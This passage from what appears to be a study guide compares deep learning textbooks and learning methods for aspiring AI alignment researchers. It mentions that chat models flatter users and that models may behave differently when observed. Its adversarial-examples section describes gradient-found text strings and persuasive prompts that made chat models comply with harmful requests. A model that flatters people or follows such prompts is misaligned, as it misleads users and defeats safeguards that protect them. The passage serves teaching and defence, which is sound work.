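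LIME is the only explanation method the chapter describes in detail. It runs the network on many inputs near the one of interest and fits a simple model to the outputs. Suppose a network's output is xy and the input is (2, 3). Near that point, the output rises by about 3 for each unit of x and 2 for each unit of y, and LIME would find roughly those slopes. The slopes describe the network only near (2, 3) and don't show that it multiplies x and y. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to find the multiplication, but the chapter doesn't cover their work.

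In the later pages, LaCroix and Prince argue that machine learning research can't be free of values. Acting on an uncertain prediction requires someone to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. If that person decides that missing a harmful message is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block everything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, because at 10% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The Bishops teach this kind of calculation on pages 139–142, without the ethics. LaCroix and Prince conclude that researchers share responsibility for how people use their work, and that many social problems need more than a technical solution.

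This is a good argument, but it won't prepare anyone to do alignment research. LaCroix and Prince say they want to start conversations, not give advice, and most of the chapter covers subjects such as privacy, fraud and employment. The chapter has no method for testing whether a model behaves differently when observed, or for supervising work that people can't check themselves. The first six pages are worth reading for their vocabulary. Problem 21.2, on how Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") applies to loss functions, is the best exercise in the chapter for an alignment learner.

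### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have revived an older topic that Prince leaves out. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so units are hard to interpret one at a time. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. If so, researchers need a way to find those directions.

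*Sparse coding* is a method for this kind of problem. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it in section 13.4 of their chapter *Linear Factor Models*. It describes each data vector x as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary is a matrix W, and the vector h holds the amount of each entry. The method chooses h to minimize

‖x − Wh‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

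The first term measures the error in reconstructing x, and the second, the *sparsity penalty*, pushes most of the amounts to zero.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We can write x exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, where the coefficients add up to 7, or as 5 times the third, which has a lower penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) is the model's direction for "legal language", using it gives a researcher a single feature with a meaning, which the numbers 3 and 4 lack.

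The penalty also makes the amounts too small. With λ = 1, the loss from using h of the third direction is (5 − h)² + h, which is lowest at h = 4.5 rather than 5. A hard limit on the number of non-zero amounts avoids this shrinkage. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such a method in section 7.10, in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*. Researchers now use a similar idea in "top-k" autoencoders, which keep only the k largest amounts.

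Sparse coding has to solve a small optimization problem for every x, which is slow for billions of tokens. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) trains a network to estimate the amounts in one pass:

h = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d h + b_d
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

Here x is typically a vector from the residual stream or a feedforward layer. The columns of the decoder matrix W_d are the dictionary, and they usually far outnumber the entries of x. Researchers normally fix the length of each column, because otherwise the network could halve h and double W_d, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

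Goodfellow and colleagues cover sparse autoencoders in section 14.2.1 of their chapter *Autoencoders*, and the Bishops give them about half a page in section 19.1.3. Both books give essentially the same loss as interpretability papers, so a reader of either can follow the method in those papers. Goodfellow and colleagues expected people to use the features for another task, such as classification, but interpretability researchers study the features themselves by looking at which texts activate each one and what happens when they change it.

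Section 13.4 also warns that a learned encoder may fail on inputs unlike its training data, even when a good sparse description exists. Sparse coding usually avoids this error because it solves for each input's description separately. The warning is more important now than it was in 2016 because safety researchers often care most about unusual inputs, where a sparse autoencoder is least reliable.

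Researchers were most enthusiastic about SAEs in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) split a 512-unit layer of a small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly by amplifying one of them.

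By 2025, researchers had become less optimistic about SAEs. A Google DeepMind team reported that SAEs did worse than simple *linear probes* at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave further SAE work a lower priority. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starts and found that, in a large SAE, only about 30% of the features matched across runs. An SAE's features are therefore not a unique inventory of what a model represents. SAEs are still useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses, but the absence of a "deception" feature would be poor evidence that a model isn't deceptive.

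A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations, usually by logistic regression. The Bishops teach logistic regression in chapter 5, on single-layer networks for classification. This may be the most practical chapter in the first third of the book for an interpretability researcher, though some readers find it old-fashioned.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail. The standard first method changes every entry of the input x by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

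x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Adversarial examples can be made by using backpropagation to change the input instead of the weights. In section 7.13 of Goodfellow and colleagues' book, an image network classifies a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for a person to see, it classifies the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which Goodfellow co-wrote, argues that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain why these examples fool networks. Researchers had first suspected that networks were too nonlinear. Suppose a linear model's weights are all 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker changes each input by 0.007. Each change moves the output by only 0.0007, but the attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that their effects add up. The output then moves by 0.07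 with 100 inputs and by 7 with 10,000.

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which adds such examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues present it as a form of regularization that can also reduce errors on ordinary test data. Later researchers, using stronger attacks, often found that it increased those errors, so their account needs updating.

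The Bishops cover adversarial attacks in about two pages, in section 10.3.4, straight after *saliency maps*, which use gradients to show which pixels affect a network's decision. This order lets readers see that the same calculation helps both researchers and attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues better explain why the attacks work and how to defend against them.

Neither book prepares a reader for attacks on language models. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, and has to replace whole tokens. Zou and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find candidate replacements, and produced strings of odd-looking text that made chat models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose gradients they couldn't compute. Attackers can also write a persuasive prompt, which may look nothing like the original request. A defence that works for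 all tiny changes to an image doesn't guarantee protection against such prompts.

### Newer sources for the gaps

The largest gap is post-training, and the best source for it is Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert wrote it for people with some quantitative background, and covers definitions and data collection before the algorithms. The version dated 16 April 2025 is free. Manning, which publishes an edition, lists separate chapters on learning from written answers, reward models and reinforcement learning, and says the book also covers DPO and verifiable rewards. Readers who have finished chapter 19 of Prince should know enough mathematics for it. For readers who want an article instead of a book, RBC Borealis has a good free tutorial on the mathematics of RLHF and DPO.

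François Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023) is of limited help here, despite its recent update. Version 1.3, released on 12 May 2026, mainly added a section on large-scale training. Fleuret had added two paragraphs on RLHF in September 2023. Chapter 8, on working with limited resources, is more useful. It covers LoRA and *quantization* (storing weights with fewer bits), which are practical subjects for a self-learner with one graphics card. The PDF is free, and Fleuret sells a paperback for $9. He warns that the $40 version on Amazon is unauthorized.

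Readers who want more theory behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can turn to the 2026 book by Buchanan, Pai, Wang and Ma. Section 2.3 of its chapter *Learning Linear and Independent Structures* covers sparse coding with dictionaries that have more entries than the data have dimensions, which is the usual case in interpretability. It is best read after section 13.4 of Goodfellow and colleagues' book, and most people can start using SAEs without it.

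| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | section 20.9.1 | 373–398 | no chapter | nothing at first |
| Post-training | no section | 397–398 | part of 390–394 | Lambert |
| Value alignment | no section | 420–426 | no section | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Sparse coding | section 13.4 | no section | no section | Buchanan and colleagues, section 2.3 |
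| Sparse autoencoders | sections 7.10 and 14.2.1 | no section | 566–567 | Bricken and colleagues |
| Linear probes | no section | no section | 157–163, as logistic regression | the 2025 comparison with SAEs |
| Adversarial examples | from 261 | 413–414 | 306–308 | Zou and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on a small budget | no section | no section | 392–393 | *The Little Book*, chapter 8 |

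## What alignment study guides say about textbooks

In 2016, a careers organisation told aspiring alignment researchers to read twelve chapters of the Goodfellow book. Its 2025 list of 67 resources for people entering the field includes no textbooks. Other guides published between those years show much the same change. They recommend that newcomers start with coding exercises and small research projects, learning theory when a project requires it.

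### Twelve chapters in 2016

The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote the earlier reading list, *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016), for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. He intended it for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people from other fields who were thinking of moving into AI safety. A note that 80,000 Hours added in April 2024 dates the list to August 2016. That date fits the choice of the Goodfellow book, which was free online by then but not yet in print.

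Leike assigned chapters 1 to 12 of the Goodfellow book. He listed chapters 1 to 6 of Michael Nielsen's free online introduction as a more entry-level choice. The Goodfellow assignment leaves out the eight chapters on research ideas, which was sensible in 2016. But interpretability researchers later needed chapters 13 and 14, which cover sparse coding and autoencoders.

Leike also warned that textbooks were "likely to become obsolete quickly" because deep learning was moving so fast. He was right about network designs, since the transformer appeared ten months later, but the chapters on backpropagation and overfitting are still useful.

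Besides deep learning, Leike assigned 12 chapters of a statistics textbook, 7 on reinforcement learning, 17 on classical AI and 9 on game theory. With the Goodfellow chapters, that makes 57, not counting the general machine learning textbooks, including Christopher Bishop's from 2006. At a chapter a week, the 57 would take more than a year. An undergraduate has that long, and Leike thought a PhD was usually necessary to get hired as a researcher anyway. But that much reading is discouraging for someone studying in the evenings after work.

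The syllabus is no longer current, and in the 2024 note 80,000 Hours points readers to newer courses and resource lists.

### Code instead of chapters

Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum*, from about 2022, is for newcomers to deep learning who already know the basics and want to work on aligning language models. He built it around papers and exercises. Its nine topics include training at scale, interpretability and scaling laws. None of the three textbooks has a section on scaling laws. Hilton expects most newcomers to find the curriculum hard, especially without a mentor, and gives separate advice on prerequisites and easier alternatives. A book like Prince's could teach the basics he assumes.

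Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has written several guides. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, written with Smith, deals most directly with background knowledge. It is undated, but it recommends a "new" video by Andrej Karpathy that came out in August 2022. The only textbooks in it are for linear algebra and Python. For machine learning, Nanda and Smith consider the popular fast.ai course more work than necessary and suggest the Karpathy video instead, with Hilton's curriculum as an optional extra. The main exercise is to write a working copy of GPT-2, using a notebook with tests that check each part.

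ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training programme that publishes its course material for self-study. Its page for people studying alone mentions no textbook and lets them choose their own pace and method. The first five days cover the fundamentals, according to ARENA's code repository. *ARENA*, an outline by someone who covered the material in a study group, lists the topics for those days. After some prerequisites, learners practise PyTorch by programming a ray tracer, which works out what light rays hit, and then move on to image networks, optimization, backpropagation, VAEs and GANs. Leike's twelve chapters cover many of the same subjects, but five days of programming can't leave much time for theory.

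80,000 Hours' list, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, dates from June 2025 but includes later changes, such as the name Coefficient Giving, which the funder Open Philanthropy adopted that November. Its section on courses has five entries, including ARENA, Hilton's curriculum and Karpathy's videos. Other sections cover project ideas, fellowships and advice from researchers.

| Guide | Date | Deep learning textbook | What learners mainly do |
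|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | August 2016 | Goodfellow book, chapters 1–12, or Nielsen, chapters 1–6, for general grounding | read, do exercises, take a research degree |
| Hilton's curriculum | about 2022 | not the basis of the course | read papers, program the methods |
| Nanda and Smith | about 2022 | none | program GPT-2 |
| ARENA, self-study page | undated | none | coding exercises |
| 80,000 Hours | June 2025, since updated | none | courses, projects, fellowships |
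| Nanda's latest guide | September 2025 | none | a month of basics, then research |

The table shows a real move away from assigned chapters, but the shift is less dramatic than it looks. Leike was helping students plan several years of study, whereas the 2025 list is for people looking for a next step. The research has also changed, and a learner can now run a small language model in a free online notebook and examine its internal workings, which wasn't an option in 2016.

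Hilton's curriculum and the guide by Nanda and Smith came out before the Prince and Bishop books. The standard textbook at the time was the Goodfellow book, which doesn't cover transformers, so it made sense to leave it out. Only the two 2025 guides, which could have listed Prince but didn't, are evidence about the newer books.

These guides don't show what learners read. Someone might skip most of a 57-chapter syllabus, or consult Prince's textbook while working through ARENA. Experiments on study methods and learners' own reports are better evidence.

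### Nanda's reasons for starting research early

Nanda gives his fullest argument in the September 2025 guide. He tells newcomers to learn the bare minimum as quickly as possible, in a month at most, and then to learn by doing research. They start with two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. They then do longer projects in sprints of a week or two, deciding after each sprint whether to continue or switch.

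His main reason is that a project shows people what they need to learn and why it matters. Someone who prepares first has to guess, and Nanda and Smith think newcomers wildly overestimate how much they need. Nanda has often seen academically minded people spend months reading papers before writing any code. He also thinks people learn skills fastest with quick feedback, and an experiment on a small model can give a result within minutes.

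Language models have made this approach easier. Nanda suggests giving a model the paper or source code and asking it to explain whatever is unclear. He also suggests describing a technique in your own words and asking the model for criticism, while pretending that someone else wrote the description so that the model is less likely to flatter you.

One of his early exercises shows that a first experiment can need little theory. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the model's activations at a middle layer over each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. If the averages were (3, 1) for the happy prompts and (1, 2) for the sad ones, the difference would be (2, −1). The learner adds this vector to the residual stream while the model writes, then asks another model to rate how happy the answers are. Anyone who has finished a textbook chapter on transformers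 can follow every step. But a higher rating might only mean that the model now uses more exclamation marks. Thinking of that possibility and testing it is a research skill that none of the three textbooks teaches.

Nanda doesn't want people to skip learning how transformers work. He and Smith say that someone who can complete their GPT-2 notebook without copying basically understands the whole architecture. That is a little generous, because a learner can pass the notebook's tests without knowing why attention scores are divided by √d.

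His advice is also limited to mechanistic interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because it needs little computing power and gives fast feedback. He assumes that readers already know basic Python and some introductory machine learning, so beginners need to learn these elsewhere first. He bases his advice partly on his experience as a mentor on MATS, a research training programme, where he says people new to the field often publish a top conference paper within months. Those people had to apply for their places and usually meet with an experienced researcher every week, so a person working alone shouldn't expect the same results.

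### The case for firmer foundations

Leike tells students to rely mainly on textbooks and lecture notes, with videos as a supplement. He also recommends plenty of exercises, so that learners understand a topic "instead of just thinking" they do. The Goodfellow book has no exercises, so students would have had to find them elsewhere for deep learning. Leike favours harder courses over easier ones, and mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied computing. He says a solid grasp of the mathematics behind statistics is very useful for theoretical work.

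This advice is strongest for people who want to do theory. They may not notice a mistake in a proof for months, because a wrong proof doesn't produce an error message. Textbook exercises with published solutions give them some of the quick feedback that Nanda gets from experiments, so his argument about feedback also supports doing these exercises.

An experimenter who applies softmax along the wrong dimension, or confuses an L2 penalty with weight decay under Adam, can also be fooled by a plausible result from the wrong calculation. Having worked through the formula by hand helps in both cases.

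The *Alignment 201 curriculum*, which follows an introductory alignment course, falls between the two. It assumes a course on deep learning and another on reinforcement learning, or equivalent knowledge. This is more than Nanda requires, and Prince's book is one way to learn it, since it covers both subjects. But the curriculum generally advises even people who meet these prerequisites to put their own engineering or research projects ahead of reading it in full.

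Leike and Nanda disagree less than their reading lists suggest. Leike also tells students to join a research group early in their degree, and Nanda expects people to go back and fill gaps as they find them. Nanda objects to finishing the preparation before starting research. Consulting a textbook as needed fits his plan well, but reading one through would take most or all of the month he allows. Future theorists have better reasons to spend longer on textbooks.

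### Michael Nielsen withdraws his book

On 27 November 2026, the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen took down *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the free introduction that Leike had listed for beginners. In a signed note on the book's website, Nielsen (2026) explains that he wrote it between 2011 and 2015, when he expected human-level AI to be many decades away. He now believes that the leading AI companies are knowingly endangering everyone, and writes that he doesn't "wish to help (even in a very small way) train people" for that work.

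He doesn't exempt people studying alignment. He thinks the deepest danger is that advanced AI will quickly discover cheap and very destructive technologies, whether people or machines control it. He compares them to the match, which costs about a cent, while protection against fire costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If technology advanced 100 times faster, a century of such problems would arrive in a year, and institutions would have no time to respond. He says aligning individual systems solves an important part of the problem, but also speeds up development by making AI products more acceptable to customers and governments.

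Nielsen also answers the common defence that a careful person working at these companies does less harm than whoever would take the job instead. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 800 million, and someone who lowered the chance to 9% would save an expected 80 million lives. The argument depends entirely on whether that person lowers the risk, and Nielsen thinks almost nobody at the companies could convince an independent jury that they do. He advises staying away from the companies and working on slowing AI down.

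Replies so far have mostly addressed his wider argument. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, nescio13 (2026) calls the withdrawal "a bit late in the day" but agrees that the companies are leaving society too little time to adapt. nescio13 is more hopeful than Nielsen is in his note, noting that countries did manage several of the twentieth century's technological dangers at the same time. nescio13 also quotes an earlier Nielsen essay and doesn't dispute the feedback loop it describes, in which training more people in technical alignment speeds up the adoption of AI, which in turn leads to more people being trained.

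Anthropic takes the opposite view in a passage that Nielsen quotes. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety leading its development. On that view, teaching future alignment staff is a benefit. Whether to teach them depends largely on whether safety work inside these companies lowers the overall risk, and the two sides disagree about that.

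Nielsen is right that some of his readers went on to build frontier AI. Winer (2026), in *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*, reports that Chris Olah and Greg Brockman credit the book with helping them into the field. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Brockman co-founded OpenAI. But two famous readers are weak evidence about the thousands of others, and Olah also helped to found mechanistic interpretability, so either side could cite him. The study guides do lead some people to the companies. Anthropic's fellowship comes first among the ten programmes that 80,000 Hours lists, although several of the others are independent. People who test AI systems for governments, or who argue for slowing AI development, need much of the same knowledge, and someone who publishes a free textbook can't choose which of these people it teaches.

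The withdrawal will probably not stop many people from learning the subject. Nielsen also removed the book's code from GitHub, but Winer counted more than 7,000 copies of the repository made by other users. The book's licence lets anyone share it non-commercially with credit. Learners who would rather respect his wishes can get a similarly gentle start from the first seven chapters of Prince, which are also free.

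## Reading cover to cover or consulting: reports and experiments

The study guides advise newcomers to start research early, which leaves little time for finishing a textbook. The three textbooks aren't all written for people who will finish them, either.

### What the authors advise

Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote the longest of the three books, tell readers to skip whatever they already know or don't need. People who know the mathematics and the basics of machine learning can skip chapters 2 to 5. Chapters 6 to 12 cover methods that the authors considered essentially solved in 2016, and someone who only wants to build a working system can stop there. A flowchart in the introduction shows which chapters depend on which, so a reader who wants the chapter on autoencoders can read just that chapter and the ones it builds on.

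Prince says on page 16 that the main text of each chapter should make sense without the notes at the end, which he treats as optional. He considers the problems less optional, quoting George Pólya's remark that mathematics "is not a spectator sport". He also recommends looking first at the appendix on notation, which someone who opens the book in the middle could easily miss. His chapters on transformers and variational autoencoders began as posts on the Borealis AI blog, whose readers hadn't read the preceding chapters. This may help explain why people can start with the transformer chapter.

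The Bishops designed their book to be read in order, with each chapter building on earlier ones. However, Microsoft's page for the book describes the chapters as bite-sized, each exploring a distinct topic, which sounds ideal for consulting. Reading the 608 pages before the appendices over two 14-week semesters works out to about 22 pages a week. Self-learners don't have the deadlines that keep students on a course to that pace.

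### Learners who worked through whole books

Nate Soares was a programmer at Google when he began studying mathematics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he reports spending just under 500 hours over 18 weeks of 2013 reading seven textbooks, five of them to the end. He then helped find a new result at a MIRI workshop and later became its executive director. But two of the five books he finished, on cognitive science and on biases in human judgment, had little to do with MIRI's research. He recommends two whole books to others with his background, and only the first two chapters of a third, *Model Theory*.

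He had found *Model Theory* very hard, because he knew some logic but had never practised it. In *On learning difficult things*, he says he needed about three passes through each chapter. After the first pass he could check every step of a proof, and after the second he understood what the theorems meant. He didn't see why anyone would want to prove them until the third. He spent only 30–50% of his planned study time actually studying, compared with a guess of 80% for other books. He then moved on to a logic textbook and found it easy. He thinks this was an efficient way to learn both subjects, but he wouldn't wish it on anyone else.

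As a graduate student in early 2018, Alex Turner read roughly one textbook a month. He reviewed them online as TurnTrout in *Becoming Stronger*, a series covering books on set theory, linear algebra, statistics and analysis. Three years later he advised people to learn the most useful 20–40% of a textbook rather than finish it, since an important idea will turn up again elsewhere. He admitted that he had finished books partly to be able to say so. He had become better at reading mathematics and writing proofs, but thought he had failed to retain about 95% of the content. In an interview in early 2020, he couldn't work out an integral from high school calculus, although he had revised calculus the previous spring.

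Turner's experience is weaker evidence against reading cover to cover than he suggests. He forgot the material because he stopped using it, and he would presumably have forgotten it too if he had read only a well-chosen 30% of each book. His own remedy was to use flashcards to review what he had read.

Yuxi Liu worked through a deep learning book, though a much more theoretical one than the three compared here. Liu (2024), in *Suggestions and errata for The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, gives page-by-page corrections and shorter derivations. Several of the suggestions could only come from someone who had read widely in the book:

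- Comments on stochastic gradient descent are scattered through the text, so Liu collected them in one place.
- Calculations in chapters 6 and 10 are both examples of kernel regression, a standard statistical method that Liu thinks the book should introduce earlier.
- The best explanation of what a kernel does (roughly, it describes how similar the network's responses to two inputs are) is in a footnote in chapter 6. Liu would move it to chapter 1.

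Someone who looked up stochastic gradient descent in that book might find only one of the comments. But Liu, who also simplified an integral by noticing a resemblance to special relativity, isn't a typical reader.

### Learners who took a chapter or a notebook

One learner following Nanda's latest guide already knew linear algebra and planned to start with chapter 12 of Prince's book, on transformers. The next item was Elhage and colleagues' paper on transformer circuits, which the learner described as rather too complicated for now. This isn't surprising, since the chapter doesn't teach all the mathematics the paper uses. The learner also used one of Nanda's notebooks to program a small version of GPT-2.

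People who learn mainly from exercises skip things too. *ARENA learning experience* reports spending 42.7 hours on ARENA's course, 8.7 of them on the fundamentals, and skipping the ray tracer as too advanced to be necessary. In *deco's quick takes*, deco complains that ARENA's fast pace encourages people to skim the reading to finish a notebook in a day. deco learned more from additional reading, videos and flashcards, and made a copy of the syllabus to follow more slowly.

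In *TT self study journal 1*, an alignment learner with a minor in mathematics says that reading a textbook and understanding everything in it can be painfully slow. A commenter replies that skimming textbooks has generally been an easy way to understand the concepts. Both can be true because recognizing an idea takes much less work than learning to use it.

A Goodreads reviewer of the Goodfellow book decided after 220 pages that they had learned nothing about deep learning. The preliminary chapters can't be the whole reason, because anyone reading straight through would have passed the 20 pages on backpropagation by then. The reviewer had trouble following even familiar material and wondered "how many people actually read it."

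All these accounts come from people who chose to write about their studies. Suppose 100 people start a textbook, five finish, and all five post about it, while only two of the other 95 do. Someone searching online will find five successes and two failures, when there were actually 95 failures. Soares wrote his account just after MIRI had made him a research associate, and someone who had studied for 500 hours and failed would have had less reason to write. The selection probably works the other way for angry book reviews.

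### How much of a book people finish

Nobody seems to have published a survey or usage data on how much of these books alignment learners read. Download and sales figures don't measure this, because a person can download Prince's PDF or buy a book and never open it.

In his acknowledgments, Prince thanks more than 200 people by name for their help and advice, and singles out three for reading the whole book. This is only weak evidence that few learners read it cover to cover, because others may also have read it all, and people commenting on a draft have different aims from learners.

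Data on other groups suggest that finishing is uncommon without outside pressure. Clump and colleagues (2004) surveyed 423 psychology students, who reported doing about 27% of their assigned reading before class and 70% before an exam. These are the students' own estimates, so the true figures may be lower. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that about 3% of all participants in Harvard and MIT's free online courses completed their course in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate.

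These numbers come from online courses, where many people enrol just to look around, so they may not apply to textbooks. Someone who opens a book to find one formula doesn't need to finish it. But a self-learner who plans to read 500 pages with no exam at the end should take the numbers seriously, and choose an order in which the first 100 pages are useful even if they read no further.

### Experiments on rereading and recall

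Psychologists have run many experiments on what people should do with a text after reading it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 undergraduates short passages on scientific topics. The students either read a passage twice, or read it once and then wrote down everything they could remember, without feedback. The table shows how much of the passage they recalled on a later test.

| | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After a week |
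|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |

Rereading gave better results for the first five minutes but worse results after that, so learners who judge a study method by how well they know a chapter the evening they study it will tend to pick the wrong method.

Karpicke and Blunt (2011) compared recall with concept mapping, an active way of studying in which students diagram a text's ideas and their connections. In their first experiment, 80 students read a science text. One group then drew a concept map with the text in front of them. Another group put the text away, wrote down what they remembered, reread the text and repeated the recall. Both groups spent the same total time. A week later, the recall group scored about 67% on a test that included questions requiring inference, and the mapping group about 45%. The students had predicted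 that recall would work worst and repeated reading best.

In a second experiment, 120 students used both methods, each on a different text. Recall worked better for 101 of them, and it worked better even when the final test was to draw a concept map.

These texts were a few hundred words long and needed no mathematics. A chapter on backpropagation is much longer, and its parts depend on each other. Van Gog and Sweller (2015) argued that the benefit of recall shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex in this way. They cited an experiment by van Gog and Kester (2012), in which 40 students learned to find faults in electrical circuits. Some only studied worked examples, while others alternated between studying an example and solving a similar problem. The groups did equally well after five minutes, but a week later those who had only studied examples did better. Karpicke and Aue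 (2015) replied that many other experiments show a benefit with complex texts, and that van Gog and Sweller had left out much of this evidence.

Both sides can be partly right. Recalling a method helps only if the reader has learned it correctly, and a beginner may not have done so after one example. A reader of Prince's chapter on backpropagation could reasonably follow the eight-parameter example twice before closing the book and trying to reproduce it. The case for recall is stronger for the definitions of learning rate, batch and epoch, because writing those down from memory is much closer to what Karpicke and Blunt tested.

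### Experiments on self-explanation

*Self-explanation* means stopping to tell yourself why a step follows or how it fits with what came before. For example, a reader who sees that attention scores are divided by √d would ask why the divisor isn't d. Chi and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth-grade students explain each sentence of a text on the circulatory system, while ten others read the text twice. From a test before the reading to one after it, scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. An estimate from 24 children is rough, but Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons from later research and also found a clear average benefit of about half a standard deviation.

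Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) ran the experiments closest to reading a technical book. They gave mathematics undergraduates a short booklet on how to explain each line of a proof to themselves, by identifying the idea behind it and linking it to earlier lines. These students then understood an unfamiliar proof better than students who hadn't used the booklet, and in another experiment the benefit lasted until a later test. Proofs resemble derivations in deep learning textbooks, such as the one for the evidence lower bound, so this result probably applies to those books better than the results from texts on sea otters or blood circulation.

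Soares found something similar on his own. When he could finish a chapter of *Model Theory* but not solve the problems, he explained the ideas in his own words in a text file. Problems that had seemed unapproachable often became easy, and he found places where he had only thought he understood.

None of these experiments compares reading a book cover to cover with consulting it. They test ways of studying the text, and their findings apply to either approach. They do suggest that someone who studies 150 pages by recalling and explaining them will probably remember more useful material than someone who spends the same time reading 500.

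### Studying with AI explanations

Learners who once had to find the right page in a textbook can now ask a language model to explain the page, or ask it their question without opening the book. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a learner describes asking a built-in AI coach about unfamiliar terms and arguments in the course readings. The learner found that the coach felt like a teaching assistant and saved them from opening many browser tabs. This is one person's impression, but avoiding interruptions is an advantage when one unknown symbol can stop a reader partway through a chapter.

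Experiments show that the effect on learning depends on how people use the help:

- **Practice problems.** Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. An ordinary chat version raised their practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and did no such harm on the exam, though it didn't help there either.
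- **Reading.** Kreijkes and colleagues (2025) had about 400 English students aged 14 and 15 study history passages. Three days later, students understood and remembered more if they had taken notes, with or without a language model, than if they had only used the model. Most of them preferred the model.
- **Learning a programming library.** Shen and Tamkin (2026), at Anthropic, gave 52 programmers tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without, and weren't significantly faster.
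- **University physics.** Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 Harvard students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written its instructions carefully and supplied it with step-by-step solutions.

The programming experiment is the most relevant to alignment learners, because they often study by writing code with an unfamiliar library. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it do the coding tended to do badly. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The physics result is encouraging, but it compares a tutor with a class, and a general chatbot has no prepared solutions to guide it.

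Models have improved a lot since these experiments, so they should give fewer wrong explanations. But that may not reduce the harm in the Turkish experiment, because students have even more reason to copy from a tool that is usually right. A reader can ask a model why a line in Prince is true, then close the chat and explain the line again from memory. This combines the model's help with the recall that seems to make learning last.

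### Does reading through reveal hidden gaps?

People who read a book in order meet topics they would never have looked up. For instance, a learner who has read about underfitting and overfitting has no reason to search for double descent, and may go on believing that a larger model must eventually do worse. Prince covers double descent in chapter 8, so anyone who reads the whole chapter will learn about it.

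But a reader can meet a topic without discovering a gap in their knowledge. Karpicke and Blunt's students expected the most from repeated reading, although it was a poor way to prepare for the test. Soares discovered his trouble with logic when he had to use it, not by reading about it. Reading cover to cover therefore reveals gaps much better when the reader also does problems, so the argument is weak for the Goodfellow book, which has none.

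Readers also can't tell from a book what it leaves out. Someone could finish all three without learning about scaling laws or how researchers use sparse autoencoders to interpret language models. They would discover those gaps in an afternoon if they tried and failed to read a current paper.

### Does consulting leave foundations missing?

The argument for consulting a textbook is that people learn an idea better when they need it. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which students tried to solve a problem either before or after a lesson on it. Those who tried first did about 0.36 standard deviations better, enough to move an average student to around the 64th percentile. This supports opening a textbook after getting stuck. However, teachers in such studies usually choose problems that prepare students for the lesson, and a bug in a training script may have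 nothing to do with the chapter the learner opens.

The usual objection is that the page in question depends on earlier ones. In Prince's book this is often manageable. Someone who wants to understand chapter 12 but has never studied neural networks could go back for the following:

| What the chapter assumes | Pages in the Prince book | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with one hidden layer | 25–36 | 12 |
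| Deep networks and matrix notation | 45–49 | 5 |
| Softmax | 67–69 | 3 |
| Residual connections and normalization | 189–194 | 6 |
| Transformers | 207–239 | 33 |

That is 59 pages, compared with 223 for everything from chapter 2 to the end of chapter 12, but only someone who already knew what the chapter assumes could make the list easily. Learners go back to look up words they don't recognize. They are less likely to look up something that seems familiar, as logic did to Soares, and may copy a softmax into their code without knowing which of its outputs should add up to 1.

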